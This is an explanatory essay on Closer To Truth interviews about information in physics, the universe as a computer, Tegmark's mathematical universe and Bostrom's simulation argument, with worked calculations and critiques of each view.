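# Closer To Truth on computation, information and whether the universe is a computer

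## What has Closer To Truth asked about information and the cosmos?

Closer To Truth is an American television and online interview series about cosmology, consciousness and religion. The weekly half-hour programme has aired since 2000, and more than 200 public television stations carry it. Robert Lawrence Kuhn created the series, writes it and conducts the interviews. He has a doctorate in brain research from UCLA and has also worked as an investment banker and an adviser to the Chinese government. According to its *Meet the Team* page, the archive includes more than 500 thinkers and 5,000 videos. Kuhn tends to interview as a doubter. In one interview, the physicist Max Tegmark hoped for a measurement that would show whether a patient or a machine is conscious, and Kuhn replied "I'm really a skeptic on that" to the idea.

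Part of the series is about the foundations of physics. Some physicists think that information is the basic stuff of the universe and that matter comes second, and some add that the universe is a computer. In *Forget Space-Time*, a Space.com essay that grew out of two episodes, Kuhn wrote that the idea first struck him as "a metaphor on steroids".

### The interviews

"What is Information?" (season 14, episode 3) first aired on New York's CUNY TV on 22 September 2015. CUNY TV's *What is Information?* (2015) lists the guests as Tegmark, the physicist Paul Davies, the quantum-computing researcher Seth Lloyd, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. "Does Information Create the Cosmos?" followed three episodes later. The Closer To Truth podcast listing names its guests as Lloyd, the physicists Sean Carroll, Raphael Bousso and Alan Guth, and the neuroscientist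 Christof Koch. Kuhn also asked the philosopher David Chalmers whether information creates the cosmos in a separate Closer To Truth interview.

There is a good deal more online. The Closer To Truth topic page has seven playlists on information, nearly seven hours in all, and the two-part "Is the Cosmos a Computer?" accounts for 16 videos and just under two of those hours. Its blurb separates people who use the computer as a metaphor from those who hold that the cosmos really is one. Guests who took the question include the Nobel laureate David Gross, the string theorist Leonard Susskind, the quantum-computing pioneer David Deutsch, the astrophysicist Fred Adams and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. (Gross needed less than two minutes, to go by the reposted clip *David J. Gross: Is the Cosmos a Computer?*.)

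Kuhn has returned to the subject repeatedly. Closer To Truth's *Stephen Wolfram on Physics and Computation* (2025) is a 42-minute conversation with the physicist and software entrepreneur about how simple rules might generate complex realities. In January 2026, in Closer To Truth's *Vlatko Vedral on Portals to a New Reality* (2026), the Oxford physicist discussed five quantum experiments that he thinks could take physics beyond its current theories. One of them amounts to entangling a human with Schrödinger's cat. Vedral returned in June with a larger claim about quantum information itself.

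### Information as a measure

Part of the difficulty is that "information" has several meanings. Kuhn's essay lists seven, from facts that someone can learn, through the content of a computation, to a power to explain "and possibly to cause". The one with an exact definition comes from the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 worked out how to measure the information in a message regardless of its meaning.

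The unit is the bit, the smallest unit of information, which settles a choice between two alternatives. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so that rare outcomes carry more than common ones, and the average over all the possible outcomes is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so a toss gives 1 bit of information. A fair die has six, so a roll gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives an average of only 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is usually predictable, and a two-headed coin gives none.

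The fraction in the die's 2.58 makes sense as an average over many throws, since nobody can write down 0.58 of a binary digit. Five throws have 7,776 possible results, and 13 binary digits provide 8,192 different labels, enough for all of them at 2.6 digits per throw. Longer runs can bring the average arbitrarily close to 2.58.

The number also depends on which alternatives someone chooses to distinguish. The die yields 2.58 bits if only the upper face matters, and more if its position on the table matters too. Information is a measure, as length is, and a table can be two metres long without being made of metres. The claim that the world is made of bits treats information as a constituent of the world, which Shannon's mathematics alone does not support.

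People who want to argue that information is a constituent of the universe, and not only a measure, often appeal to thermodynamics. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann tied the entropy of a gas, often described as its disorder, to the number of microscopic arrangements its particles could have. The general formula for that entropy contains the same "*p* log *p*" as Shannon's, multiplied by a physical constant. The philosopher of science John Norton, writing for IAI, thinks people have made far too much of this match. He argues that matching formulae are only a first hint of a connection, and concludes that no foundational connection exists between information, computation and thermodynamics.

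In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch traces the problem to Alan Turing and the other founders of computer science. They treated information as a purely mathematical abstraction, but only a physical object can compute anything. A theory that makes information part of physics has to explain how information can be both abstract and physical.

### Information before matter

John Wheeler, the American physicist who did most to spread the idea, summarized it as "it from bit", meaning that every physical thing, or "it", derives from information. Gresham College's *It from Bit* (2018), a public lecture, asks whether the universe is at heart a collection of bits rather than of particles, forces and fields. Wheeler's bits were the answers to yes-or-no questions, obtained by measurement with experimental apparatus.

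Davies describes the same move as reversing the usual order of explanation, in which matter is fundamental and information is something people read off from how matter is arranged. He told Kuhn that a small group of physicists wants to treat information and its processing as fundamental, with matter emerging from them. Davies was reporting their interest in the idea, and Kuhn calls it a minority view.

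Lloyd, in *Lloyd's It From Qubit Law*, replaces Wheeler's bit with the qubit, the quantum unit of information, which can be in a combination of its two states. Vedral also holds that the universe consists of quantum bits, according to BBC Radio 4's *Vlatko Vedral on the universe as quantum information*. Vedral (2025), in *The Physicist Who Says Reality Is Not What It Seems*, has since developed this into a picture without particles, observers, space or time. He keeps only "Q-numbers", which, unlike ordinary numbers, can give a different product when multiplied in a different order. In their June interview, *Is Quantum Information More Fundamental Than Reality?* (2026), Vedral and Kuhn discussed whether quantum information underlies quantum mechanics, and what that would mean for quantum gravity and for cosmology before the Big Bang.

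Bousso's version has the most support from physics. He told Kuhn that information is the physical system itself, not merely a model of it. His field, the study of black holes and gravity, gives him a reason to say this.

The reasoning starts from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Drop a box of hot gas into a black hole, and the entropy of the gas seems to leave the world. Bousso explained in a Closer To Truth interview how the law survives. The surface area of the black hole grows to compensate, and when the hole eventually evaporates, its radiation has a great many possible states of its own. So the area of the horizon, the surface from behind which nothing escapes, behaves as an entropy. *Information in the Holographic Universe* gives the exchange rate as one bit for every four Planck areas, a Planck area being about 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. (This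 rounds a little. The exact formula uses natural logarithms, and conversion to bits brings the figure to about 2.8 Planck areas.)

A limit for ordinary regions of space follows. Suppose the contents of a sphere had more entropy than a black hole with the same surface area. They must have less mass than that black hole, or they would already have collapsed. Adding enough matter would make them collapse into a black hole that just fills the sphere. The entropy inside would then fall to the black hole's value, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so no such sphere can exist. The area of a region's boundary therefore sets the maximum information the region can hold, on the order of 10⁶⁵ bits per square centimetre. Physicists call this the holographic bound, after holograms, which store a three-dimensional image on flat film.

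The dependence on area is strange, since doubling a sphere's radius increases its volume eightfold but its surface area only fourfold. Carroll, introducing Bousso on his own podcast, says normal physics would suggest that the information in a black hole is spread through its volume. The simple argument also assumes a static region, and it fails for parts of an expanding or collapsing universe. Bousso fixed this by counting the entropy along light rays that converge from a surface. Closer To Truth's *Raphael Bousso* page describes the result, the Bousso bound, as a general relation between the curved geometry of space-time and its information content.

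This limit supports taking information seriously in physics, since it holds whatever the region contains. But it limits how many states a region can have, so information here is still a measure. In *Why holography?* (2018), Fields, Hoffman and colleagues treat the holographic principle as a special case of a broader rule that the classical information passing between two parts of a system cannot exceed what their shared boundary can encode. If they are right, the bound concerns the information one part of the world can have about another, and it leaves open what either part consists of.

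Bousso told Kuhn that the one complete theory of quantum gravity relies on "not being in the universe that we are in". It works for an observer who sends something in from far away and watches what comes out. In cosmology the observer is inside the system, and Bousso said it is not even clear what a theory should compute. He did report one advance, which is that the number of states of everything we can see, plus the largest area that bounds the visible region, always increases.

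### Guth's objection

Guth, one of the founders of modern cosmology, told Kuhn that he saw no justification for treating information as more fundamental than the laws of physics. He said there is no real question to settle unless the bits do something different from those laws, because if two things are equivalent, nobody can validly call one more fundamental.

For example, an electron's spin, measured along any direction, is either up or down. Lloyd takes this to mean that the electron carries a bit. But "the electron carries one bit" and "the electron's spin has two distinguishable values" describe the same fact, and no experiment could support one over the other.

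Someone who puts information first could answer that predictions are not all that matters in a theory. Deutsch holds that science exists to discover what is really there and why it behaves as it does, and two theories with the same predictions can disagree about that. This is a reason to keep asking whether information or matter comes first, but it does not favor information, because a physicist who puts matter first can make the same argument.

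The better reply is to deny the equivalence, and Deutsch's constructor theory suggests how, though he did not offer it as an answer to Guth. A message can move from paper to a radio wave to a magnetic disk unchanged. Laws of motion describe how paper, waves and disks each behave, but none of these descriptions includes the fact that information can pass between them all. Deutsch therefore places information at a deeper level of physics than the laws of motion. If principles at that level ruled out some laws of motion and allowed others, information would contribute something of its own to physics, and Guth's condition would be met. Deutsch describes this as a hope. Robert Hazen and Michael Wong make a weaker claim in Quanta Magazine's *Is Information a Fundamental Force of the Universe?*, where they propose a law of nature that makes information as fundamental as mass, energy or charge. Guth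 could accept this more easily than the claim that information is more fundamental.

Kuhn's essay suggests several places to look for evidence, and they differ a good deal in what they could show:

- Information might improve the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, whose free parameters physicists have to measure because no known principle supplies their values. This test meets Guth head-on. A theory of information that yielded even one of those values would do something that the present laws do not.
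- Experiments might confirm that the universe resembles a hologram. That would strengthen the link between information and geometry, although Guth could accept it and still call the two descriptions equivalent.
- Space might turn out to be grid-like and discrete. Discreteness would suit a world of bits, but particles could live on a grid as well.
- Very precise measurements might reveal glitches, such as a drift in the speed of light. Kuhn offers this as a sign of an imperfect simulation, which is a separate matter from whether information comes before matter.

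### Four claims that the interviews run together

The glitch test is one example of a broader tendency to move from one claim to another. Kuhn reasons in the same essay that if information is primary and the universe is a computer, then simulating whole worlds should be possible in principle, so nobody can now reject the idea that ours is a simulation. Such conversations involve at least four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the rest.

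The mildest claim is that physicists can describe nature as computation, the step-by-step transformation of states according to definite rules. Weather forecasters rely on such descriptions every day, and no one concludes that the atmosphere is a computer. In nav.al's *Deutsch Files II*, Brett Hall suggested to Deutsch that a program could capture everything a tree does, yet the tree is not a computer. Wolfram, who thinks simple computational rules generate what we see in nature, warned Kuhn against imagining a little program at work inside each particle.

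The claim that the universe *is* a computer is much stronger, and it is central to digital physics, a family of views that hold that the universe fundamentally works by computation on discrete states. Scientific American's *Rebooting the Cosmos* describes the difference as computation becoming the basis of reality instead of a tool for approximating it. Lloyd defends the claim as literal fact, though he grants in Edge's *The Computational Universe* that he has not proved it. Showing that the universe is made of bits would not establish the claim, because bits compute nothing until some rule changes them.

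Tegmark claims that the universe is a mathematical structure. This could be true without any computation taking place, just as the whole numbers form a structure without anything having to compute them.

Finally, our universe may be a simulation that someone is running. Closer To Truth has a playlist on this idea, with the suggestion that a super-intelligent species made our universe much as scientists write software to simulate the weather. Only this claim requires a maker and a second, outer world, and Deutsch dislikes it for that reason. In an interview that the blog New Savanna (2021) quotes, he objects that the inhabitants of a simulation could never learn whether the computer outside was silicon or iron, or what laws of physics it obeyed. The idea also fits badly with Lloyd's picture, in which the universe is itself the computer, because a simulated universe would be a program running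 on a computer somewhere else.

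## In what sense could the universe be a computer or a mathematical structure?

### Particles that carry bits

Lloyd is the most literal of the guests who connect the universe with computing. According to Closer To Truth's *Seth Lloyd* page, he holds that the universe is one big quantum computer that produces everything around us as it runs. Lloyd builds quantum computers at MIT by storing bits on single atoms and using the atoms' normal interactions to process those bits. He told Edge that this work led him to see the rest of the world in the same terms.

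In his account, every particle carries bits, and collisions flip them. The spin of an atomic nucleus or an electron serves as a bit, with up for 0 and down for 1. A suitable magnetic field rotates the spin, and half a turn changes up to down, which is the logical operation NOT.

A computer also needs operations in which what happens to one bit depends on others. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses one that flips a third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as 1 exactly when the other two are 1, which is AND. With other inputs, the same operation performs NOT or copies a bit, and these three functions are enough to build any digital computation. Colliding particles can perform such operations because what happens to one depends on the state of the other.

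Quantum mechanics limits how fast matter can do any of this. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in the 1990s that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs at least a time π*ħ*/2*E* to reach a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. (*ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.) Each logical operation requires such a change, so no computer can exceed 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations per second. One kilogram of matter has an energy *mc*² of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives

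2 × (8.99 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Dividing the energy among more processors does not increase the total speed, because each one runs proportionally slower. Real laptops fall far short of the limit because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles. According to Lloyd, the kilogram could hold the most memory, about 10³⁰ bits, if it were turned into a nuclear fireball.

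Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the same limit to everything from which light has had time to reach us. He takes a density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years, or 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The visible region then contains roughly 10⁶⁸ joules. Dividing by *ħ* gives about 10¹⁰² operations per second, and multiplying by the age gives about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. (Lloyd ignores factors such as 2/π, so only the order of magnitude matters.)

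The number of bits comes from entropy. Matter holds the most information when all of it has turned into radiation, and the number of bits is then the number of operations raised to the power ¾, which is 10⁹⁰. If gravity can store information too, the holographic bound raises the maximum to about 10¹²⁰ bits, though Lloyd warns that an accurate figure will require a quantum theory of gravity.

Lloyd estimated that all man-made computers had performed no more than about 10³¹ operations in the two years before he wrote. The universe's total is 10⁸⁹ times as large, a difference of about 296 doublings. At one doubling every two years, computers would need just under 600 years to reach it, which matches the date Lloyd gave Edge for the latest possible end of Moore's law.

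Lloyd says the totals are the most that all the matter in the visible universe could have computed so far, and the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate it. He thinks neither interpretation should be controversial. But he says the numbers represent operations that the universe has *performed* only "if one chooses to regard the universe as performing a computation".

A difficulty with this count is that it includes changes no measurement could detect. By the formula, a single proton at rest performs about 9 × 10²³ operations a second purely because of its mass, yet in a particle with one definite energy, only the quantum phase advances. Lloyd counts each quarter-turn of phase as an operation, and he leaves open whether that is a reasonable definition for the universe as a whole.

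### Leggett's challenge

In *Is the Universe a Computer?*, Carroll describes a panel discussion at the Perimeter Institute in Canada where the Nobel laureate Anthony Leggett asked what kind of process would *not* count as a computer. Lloyd replied, "Yeah, good question." If every process counts, calling the universe a computer adds nothing to saying that it obeys laws. This objection is close to Guth's complaint about information.

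Carroll tentatively defined a computer as a system that always produces the same output from a given input. The laws of physics roughly fit this definition. But he thought this made the universe more like a calculation than a computer, with early conditions as the input and the present as the output, and he was not sure whether thinking of it that way was useful.

Lloyd gives a better answer in his paper than he did on the panel. He points out that almost any interaction between particles is enough for universal quantum logic, so the universe as a whole seems capable of universal computation. This is a definite claim about our physical laws, because it would be false in some imaginable worlds. If particles passed through one another without effect, each could still flip between its own states, but no particle's state could depend on another's, so nobody could build an AND gate. Tegmark correctly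 objects that the universe lacks the unlimited memory and time that a true universal computer needs, but every laptop lacks them too.

But universality only shows that people can make computers out of the universe. That doesn't make the universe a computer, just as a lump of clay isn't a pot because a potter can make any pot out of it.

Deutsch's work appears to close this gap. In 1985 he argued that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Lloyd later showed that it can do so efficiently when the parts of the system interact locally, using about as many quantum bits as the system has independent ways to vary. So the universe can do whatever a quantum computer can, and a large enough quantum computer can do whatever a finite universe does. This does not by itself show that they are the same thing.

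The fact that a quantum computer could simulate the universe doesn't show that the universe is one. An ordinary computer can also simulate a finite quantum system to any accuracy, given vastly more time and memory, so by the same reasoning the universe would be an ordinary computer too. Deutsch treats universality as a fact about the laws of physics, which happen to allow one kind of object to imitate all the others. The laws then explain why computers work, so using a computer to explain the laws would be circular.

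### Wolfram's simple rules

Wolfram starts from rules instead of particles. His best-known example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule, each looking only at its neighbours. In Rule 30 the cells form a single row, each either black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the cells to its left and right:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
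|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30, hence the name. Starting from one black cell, with white cells on both sides, the first four rows are

```
      1
    1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The middle cell of the third row is 0, for example, because the three cells above it are 111. After a few dozen rows much of the pattern looks random, although the table determines every cell.

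Suppose someone wants to know the colour of one cell in the millionth row. Some rules allow a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and a formula gives any cell in the millionth row directly. Wolfram thinks Rule 30 has no such formula, so the only way to find out is to work through the rows. He calls this computational irreducibility. He explains in *Computation All the Way Down* that we may know all of a system's rules and still have no faster way to learn what it will do than to run it. In Closer To Truth's *Is Mathematics Invented or Discovered?* (2025), he told Kuhn that this is also why mathematics is hard. The usual axioms fill only a couple of pages, but finding out what follows from them takes an irreducible amount of work.

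Wolfram does not propose that the universe is Rule 30. A fixed grid whose cells all update together fits badly with relativity, in which observers disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The Wolfram Physics Project, which he launched in 2020, therefore begins with no space at all. It has abstract points, relations that link them (together called a hypergraph), and a rule for rewriting small pieces of the network. One of its standard examples is

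{x, y}, {x, z} → {x, z}, {x, w}, {y, w}, {z, w}

Wherever two relations start from the same point, the rule replaces them with four and adds a new point, *w*. For example, it turns {1, 2} and {1, 3} into {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, with 4 as *w*. Two of these start from point 1, so the rule can apply again.

After enough rewrites, the network can start to resemble space. If the number of points within *r* steps of a given point grows as *r*², the network behaves like a surface, and if it grows as *r*³, like ordinary three-dimensional space. Time would be the rewriting process, and particles would be tangles that persist while the network changes around them.

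Wolfram does not think any of this makes the universe a computer. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2017), he called that an incorrect summary of his work. Asked again about the Physics Project's model in *Are you saying that the universe is a computer?* (2020), he answered "'Computational', yes", but denied that the universe was "built to be a computer". He claims that nature, at the lowest level, follows definite rules of the kind a person could program. He can answer Leggett more easily than Lloyd can, because a world with truly continuous space would not fit his models.

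### Bell's theorem and the single network

In an earlier version of this program, presented in Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, the universe is one definite network and quantum randomness only reflects our ignorance of its details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2002) raised the most precise objection in his *Book Review*, arguing that no such model can agree with both relativity and experiment.

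His argument uses a game. Alice and Bob, who are far apart and can't communicate, each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. To win, they must give different answers if both received 1, and matching answers otherwise. If both always answer 0, they win 75% of the time, and John Bell's theorem implies that no plan made in advance can do better. Players who share a pair of entangled particles can win about 80% of the time with a simple procedure that Aaronson gives, and about 85% with the best one. Experiments have confirmed that entanglement allows win rates above 75%.

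Wolfram tried to allow for this with "long-range threads", direct links in the network between particles that have once met. He also wanted causal invariance, meaning that the same history results whatever order the updates happen in. Aaronson showed that these two ideas conflict. According to relativity, neither player's move is really first, so there must be a valid order of updates in which Alice answers before anything happens on Bob's side, and her answer cannot depend on his bit. Likewise, there is a valid order in which Bob answers first, and his answer cannot depend on Alice's bit. Causal invariance requires the answers to be the same in both orders, so neither answer can depend on the other player's bit. The players can therefore win at most 75% of the time, with or without threads.

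Todd Rowland, who worked for Wolfram, replied that a single update might stretch along a thread and include both measurements, so that neither came first. Aaronson answered that the update would then single out the observers for whom its two ends are simultaneous, and relativity allows no special observers.

Aaronson himself had pointed to another way to avoid his conclusion. His argument requires every update to act on one definite network, so it fails if the basic state is a spread of many networks. The Physics Project has taken this approach. In the example above, the rule can treat either {1, 3} or {1, 4} as its {x, y}, and the two choices produce different networks. The project keeps both, along with every later branching, much as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics keeps every outcome of a measurement. This avoids Aaronson's conclusion but gives up the single definite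 network that Wolfram began with. Branching alone does not explain why the best players win 85% of the time, rather than 80% or 100%. To explain that, the model has to reproduce the exact probabilities of quantum mechanics, which Wolfram expects to emerge at large scales.

Wolfram still promotes the project. The Wolfram Physics Project's *Podcasts, Discussions & Interviews* page lists talks in 2025 at Brown University's physics department and the World Science Festival. The project's emphasis has moved from finding the one rule for our universe to what he calls the ruliad, the entangled limit of all possible computations. He told Kuhn that physics and mathematics both emerge from it for observers like us, according to Summify's *Is Mathematics Discovered or Invented?*, a summary of a later interview. This means he doesn't have to explain why our universe has one rule and not another, but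 it also makes the theory harder to test, since the ruliad includes every rule. No experiment so far favors the project over existing physics.

### Tegmark's mathematical universe

Tegmark also wants to include everything, but by everything he means all of mathematics, which doesn't have to be run as a computation. In the Closer To Truth episode on mathematics, he told Kuhn that our physical reality is one particular mathematical structure. He began with the five regular solids to argue that people invent the language of mathematics but discover its structures. The Greeks were free to choose the name "dodecahedron", he said, but "they were not free to invent the sixth one", because no sixth regular solid exists.

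The argument for the stronger claim is in Tegmark (2007), *The Mathematical Universe*. It goes as follows:

1. There is an external physical reality completely independent of humans.
2. A complete description of it must therefore make sense to aliens or machines that share none of our concepts. Words such as "particle" and "observation" are human "baggage", and the description has to do without them.
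3. Without baggage, only abstract entities and the relations between them remain, and that is what a mathematical structure is.
4. So external reality is a mathematical structure.

For instance, one system could consist of the numbers 0 and 1, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0, and another of "even" and "odd", where odd plus odd makes even. The labels differ, but every relation in one system matches a relation in the other, so Tegmark counts them as a single structure. He reasons the same way about the world. If a structure matches physical reality in every relation, he sees no meaningful sense in which the two are different things.

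The structure never changes, so he has to explain why we experience time. He imagines particles moving under Newton's laws and draws their whole history at once, with time as a fourth dimension. A particle moving steadily becomes a straight strand of spaghetti, and two particles orbiting each other become a double helix. An observer is a thick, complicated bundle of strands, and experiences its position along the bundle as the passing of time.

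The weak point in Tegmark's argument is the step from the world matching a mathematical structure to the world being one. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that reality is independent of us and that it must have a description free of human ingredients, but concludes only that the physical world *instantiates* a structure. A light switch instantiates the structure of 0 and 1 above, since pressing it twice is the same as not pressing it, but nobody thinks the switch is a piece of arithmetic. Tegmark would reply that any properties of the world beyond its structure would have no observable effects, so science has no use for them. This does not quite meet the objection, because although two mathematical structures that match completely may well be one structure, that principle covers the physical world only if the world is nothing more than a structure, which is what he set out to prove.

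*Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009) distinguishes the claim that mathematical objects exist independently of human minds from the claim that everything real reduces to them. Roger Penrose, another guest in the same episode, accepts only the first. He told Kuhn that mathematics has its own kind of reality, different from that of chairs, and that only a small part of it seems to bear on physics.

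Tegmark also cites as evidence how astonishingly well mathematics describes nature. His hypothesis would explain this, but Kuhn's other guests had their own explanations. David Gross found the success unsurprising, because humans evolved mathematics, like language, to describe the world they live in. Wolfram suspected that the argument is circular, because scientists study what their mathematics can handle and then admire how well it works. Penrose had a good reply to this kind of suspicion: Newton had data accurate to about three figures, but his theory proved accurate to about seven, and Einstein's has now held to about fourteen. Choosing convenient problems does not explain agreement in digits that nobody had yet measured. This supports the idea that the world has a precise mathematical order, but we would also expect that order if the world merely instantiated a mathematical structure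 rather than being one.

Tegmark goes further and proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically. He argues that if only one did, there would be no explanation for why it is real and the others are not. Critics object that a theory in which everything exists predicts nothing. Tegmark points out that a structure must have fully defined relations, and most things people can imagine lack them. For example, without the everyday meanings of its words, "God created Adam and Eve" means only that one element has a certain relation to two others.

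That still leaves infinitely many structures, and no agreed way to assign probabilities to them. To predict what we should expect to see, Tegmark needs to know what share of observers live in each kind of universe, but in an infinite collection the shares depend on the order of counting. If you list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. If you list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third are even. Tegmark replies that cosmologists have the same problem with the infinite space predicted by their theory of the early universe, so it can hardly be a fatal flaw in his hypothesis alone. That is fair, but it does not supply the missing predictions. *And the math will set you free* (2015) argues that if minds are computations, they could exist in any universe able to carry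 them out, and the hypothesis then predicts only that ours is complex enough to do so.

Another worry comes from Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. If the universe is mathematical, it may be incomplete or undefined too. Gödel's theorem is about axioms and proofs, though, and the whole numbers can be a definite structure even if no list of axioms captures every truth about them. Tegmark still takes the worry seriously, and compares two questions about a number *n*. A program can always find out whether *n* is prime, because it has only finitely many divisors to try. To find out whether any two primes above *n* differ by two, a program could search upward, but it would never stop if there were no such pair.

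Tegmark's remedy is the computable universe hypothesis, which admits only structures whose relations a program can work out in a finite number of steps. The computations define how the parts of a structure are related but don't advance it from one moment to the next, so the hypothesis doesn't make the universe a running program. The restriction also helps with probabilities, because each structure now has a finite description. Tegmark suggests giving a description of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a structure with a 10-bit description gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. This weighting might help explain why our laws are so simple. But the length of a description depends on the code it's written in, and he knows of no obvious choice of code.

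Tegmark admits that the restriction also conflicts with nearly every successful theory in physics. These theories use continuous quantities, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits, so a program could not even read it in. The computable version therefore rules out general relativity and quantum field theory as they stand, including the curved space-time that Tegmark offered Kuhn as an example of the kind of structure we might live in. To keep the restriction, physicists would have to replace the real numbers with a smaller, computable set, or show that the continuum is only an approximation to something discrete.

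## Could our universe be a simulation?

In *Is Our Universe a Fake?* (2015), Kuhn admits that the idea of a simulated universe first struck him as "sophomoric". The essay describes a Closer To Truth episode whose guests persuaded him to take it more seriously, though not all of them believed it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks of himself as a pattern of information, suggested that our universe might be a student's science experiment in another one. David Brin, a space scientist and science fiction writer, imagined that it is really 2050 and we are in a simulation of the early 21st century. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called the idea "a bit flaky" but fascinating. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, discussed how we might find out, and Davies used the idea to argue against the multiverse.

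The episode's main argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He told Kuhn that in his scenario brains are part of the program, down to their neurons and synapses, unlike in *The Matrix*, where real brains in vats receive false sensory inputs.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical laws allow. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, which re-create the entire mental history of people like its forebears. He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the processes of a human brain in enough detail. He then argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

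1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The simulation hypothesis corresponds only to the last of these. The argument for the whole set is a short piece of arithmetic:

f = f_P·f_I·N / (f_P·f_I·N + 1)

Here f is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number of simulations an interested civilisation runs. The product f_P·f_I·N is therefore the average number of simulated histories for every original one, and the 1 represents the original history.

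Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.01), one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), and each interested one runs a million (N = 1,000,000). That gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for each original one, so the simulated fraction f is 100/101, or about 0.99. For f to be 1% with the same N, f_P × f_I would have to be about one in a hundred million. Bostrom expects N to be far more than a million, so f can be small only if f_P or f_I is extremely close to zero.

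(The formula counts histories, and it gives the right fraction of people only if original and simulated histories have about the same average population. In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for cases where they don't.)

Bostrom applies the formula to you in particular by adding what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about which group you are in, your credence that you live in a simulation should be x. He compares this to a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it.

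In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) acknowledges that we could be the original people, living before anyone has built the simulations. But if most people with experiences like ours lived in simulations, and they all guessed that they were the originals, most would be wrong.

Bostrom does not claim that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three propositions, and he now gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" without naming a number. He notes that many people who accept the argument say it is obvious which proposition is true, but they disagree about which.

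### Kuhn's five premises

Kuhn's essay gives a stronger version of the argument. In his account, either *all* civilisations die out before they mature, or *all* mature ones lose interest in simulations, or we live in a simulation. For the first two options, Bostrom says only that extinction is "very likely" or that running many simulations is "extremely unlikely", which leaves room for exceptions. If just one of a billion civilisations at our level went on to run a thousand ancestor-simulations, not all would have died out or lost interest, yet only one history in a million would be a simulation. This case is consistent with Bostrom's version but contradicts Kuhn's.

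Kuhn finds five premises in the argument:

1. Other intelligent civilisations exist.
2. Their technologies grow exponentially.
3. They do not all go extinct.
4. There is no universal ban on simulations or barrier to them.
5. Consciousness can be simulated.

He agrees that if all five premises are true, we are probably living in a simulation. He adds that anyone who rejects a premise must reject it for all civilisations, at all times and in all universes, which "makes no sense" to him. But he doesn't believe the conclusion, and says only that "something's amiss".

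Kuhn can't be fully right on all three points, because if the logic works and the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. He could still reasonably find each premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. Someone who is 80% confident in each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 33% confident that all five are true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

His "no exceptions" rule also affects the premises differently. It would be a remarkable coincidence if every civilisation destroyed itself, or if every one enforced a ban. But if computers can't be conscious, that is true everywhere without any coincidence. Kuhn says elsewhere in the essay that it is "not obvious" to him that copying a brain's physical states would reproduce its mental states, so the premise that computers can be conscious is the most natural one for him to give up.

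Kuhn's list also doesn't quite match Bostrom's argument. It includes other civilisations, which Bostrom doesn't need because our own descendants could run the simulations, and exponential growth, which he doesn't need because it makes no difference if the technology takes hundreds of thousands of years to develop. It leaves out the indifference principle, which his argument requires.

### What a simulation would cost

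Rees told Kuhn that the real question is the limits of computing power. Astronomers already simulate colliding galaxies, and he thought it "not crazy" that a computer in the far future could simulate a fairly large fraction of a world.

Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate human history by counting only human brains. He assumes 100 billion people who live 50 years each, 30 million seconds in a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, and arrives at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (The factors actually multiply to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even with the corrected upper figure, it could simulate human history more than 60,000 times a second, or a billion times in a few hours. Kuhn is therefore right that a single determined civilisation could make simulated people the majority, if it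 devoted enough of its computing to the project.

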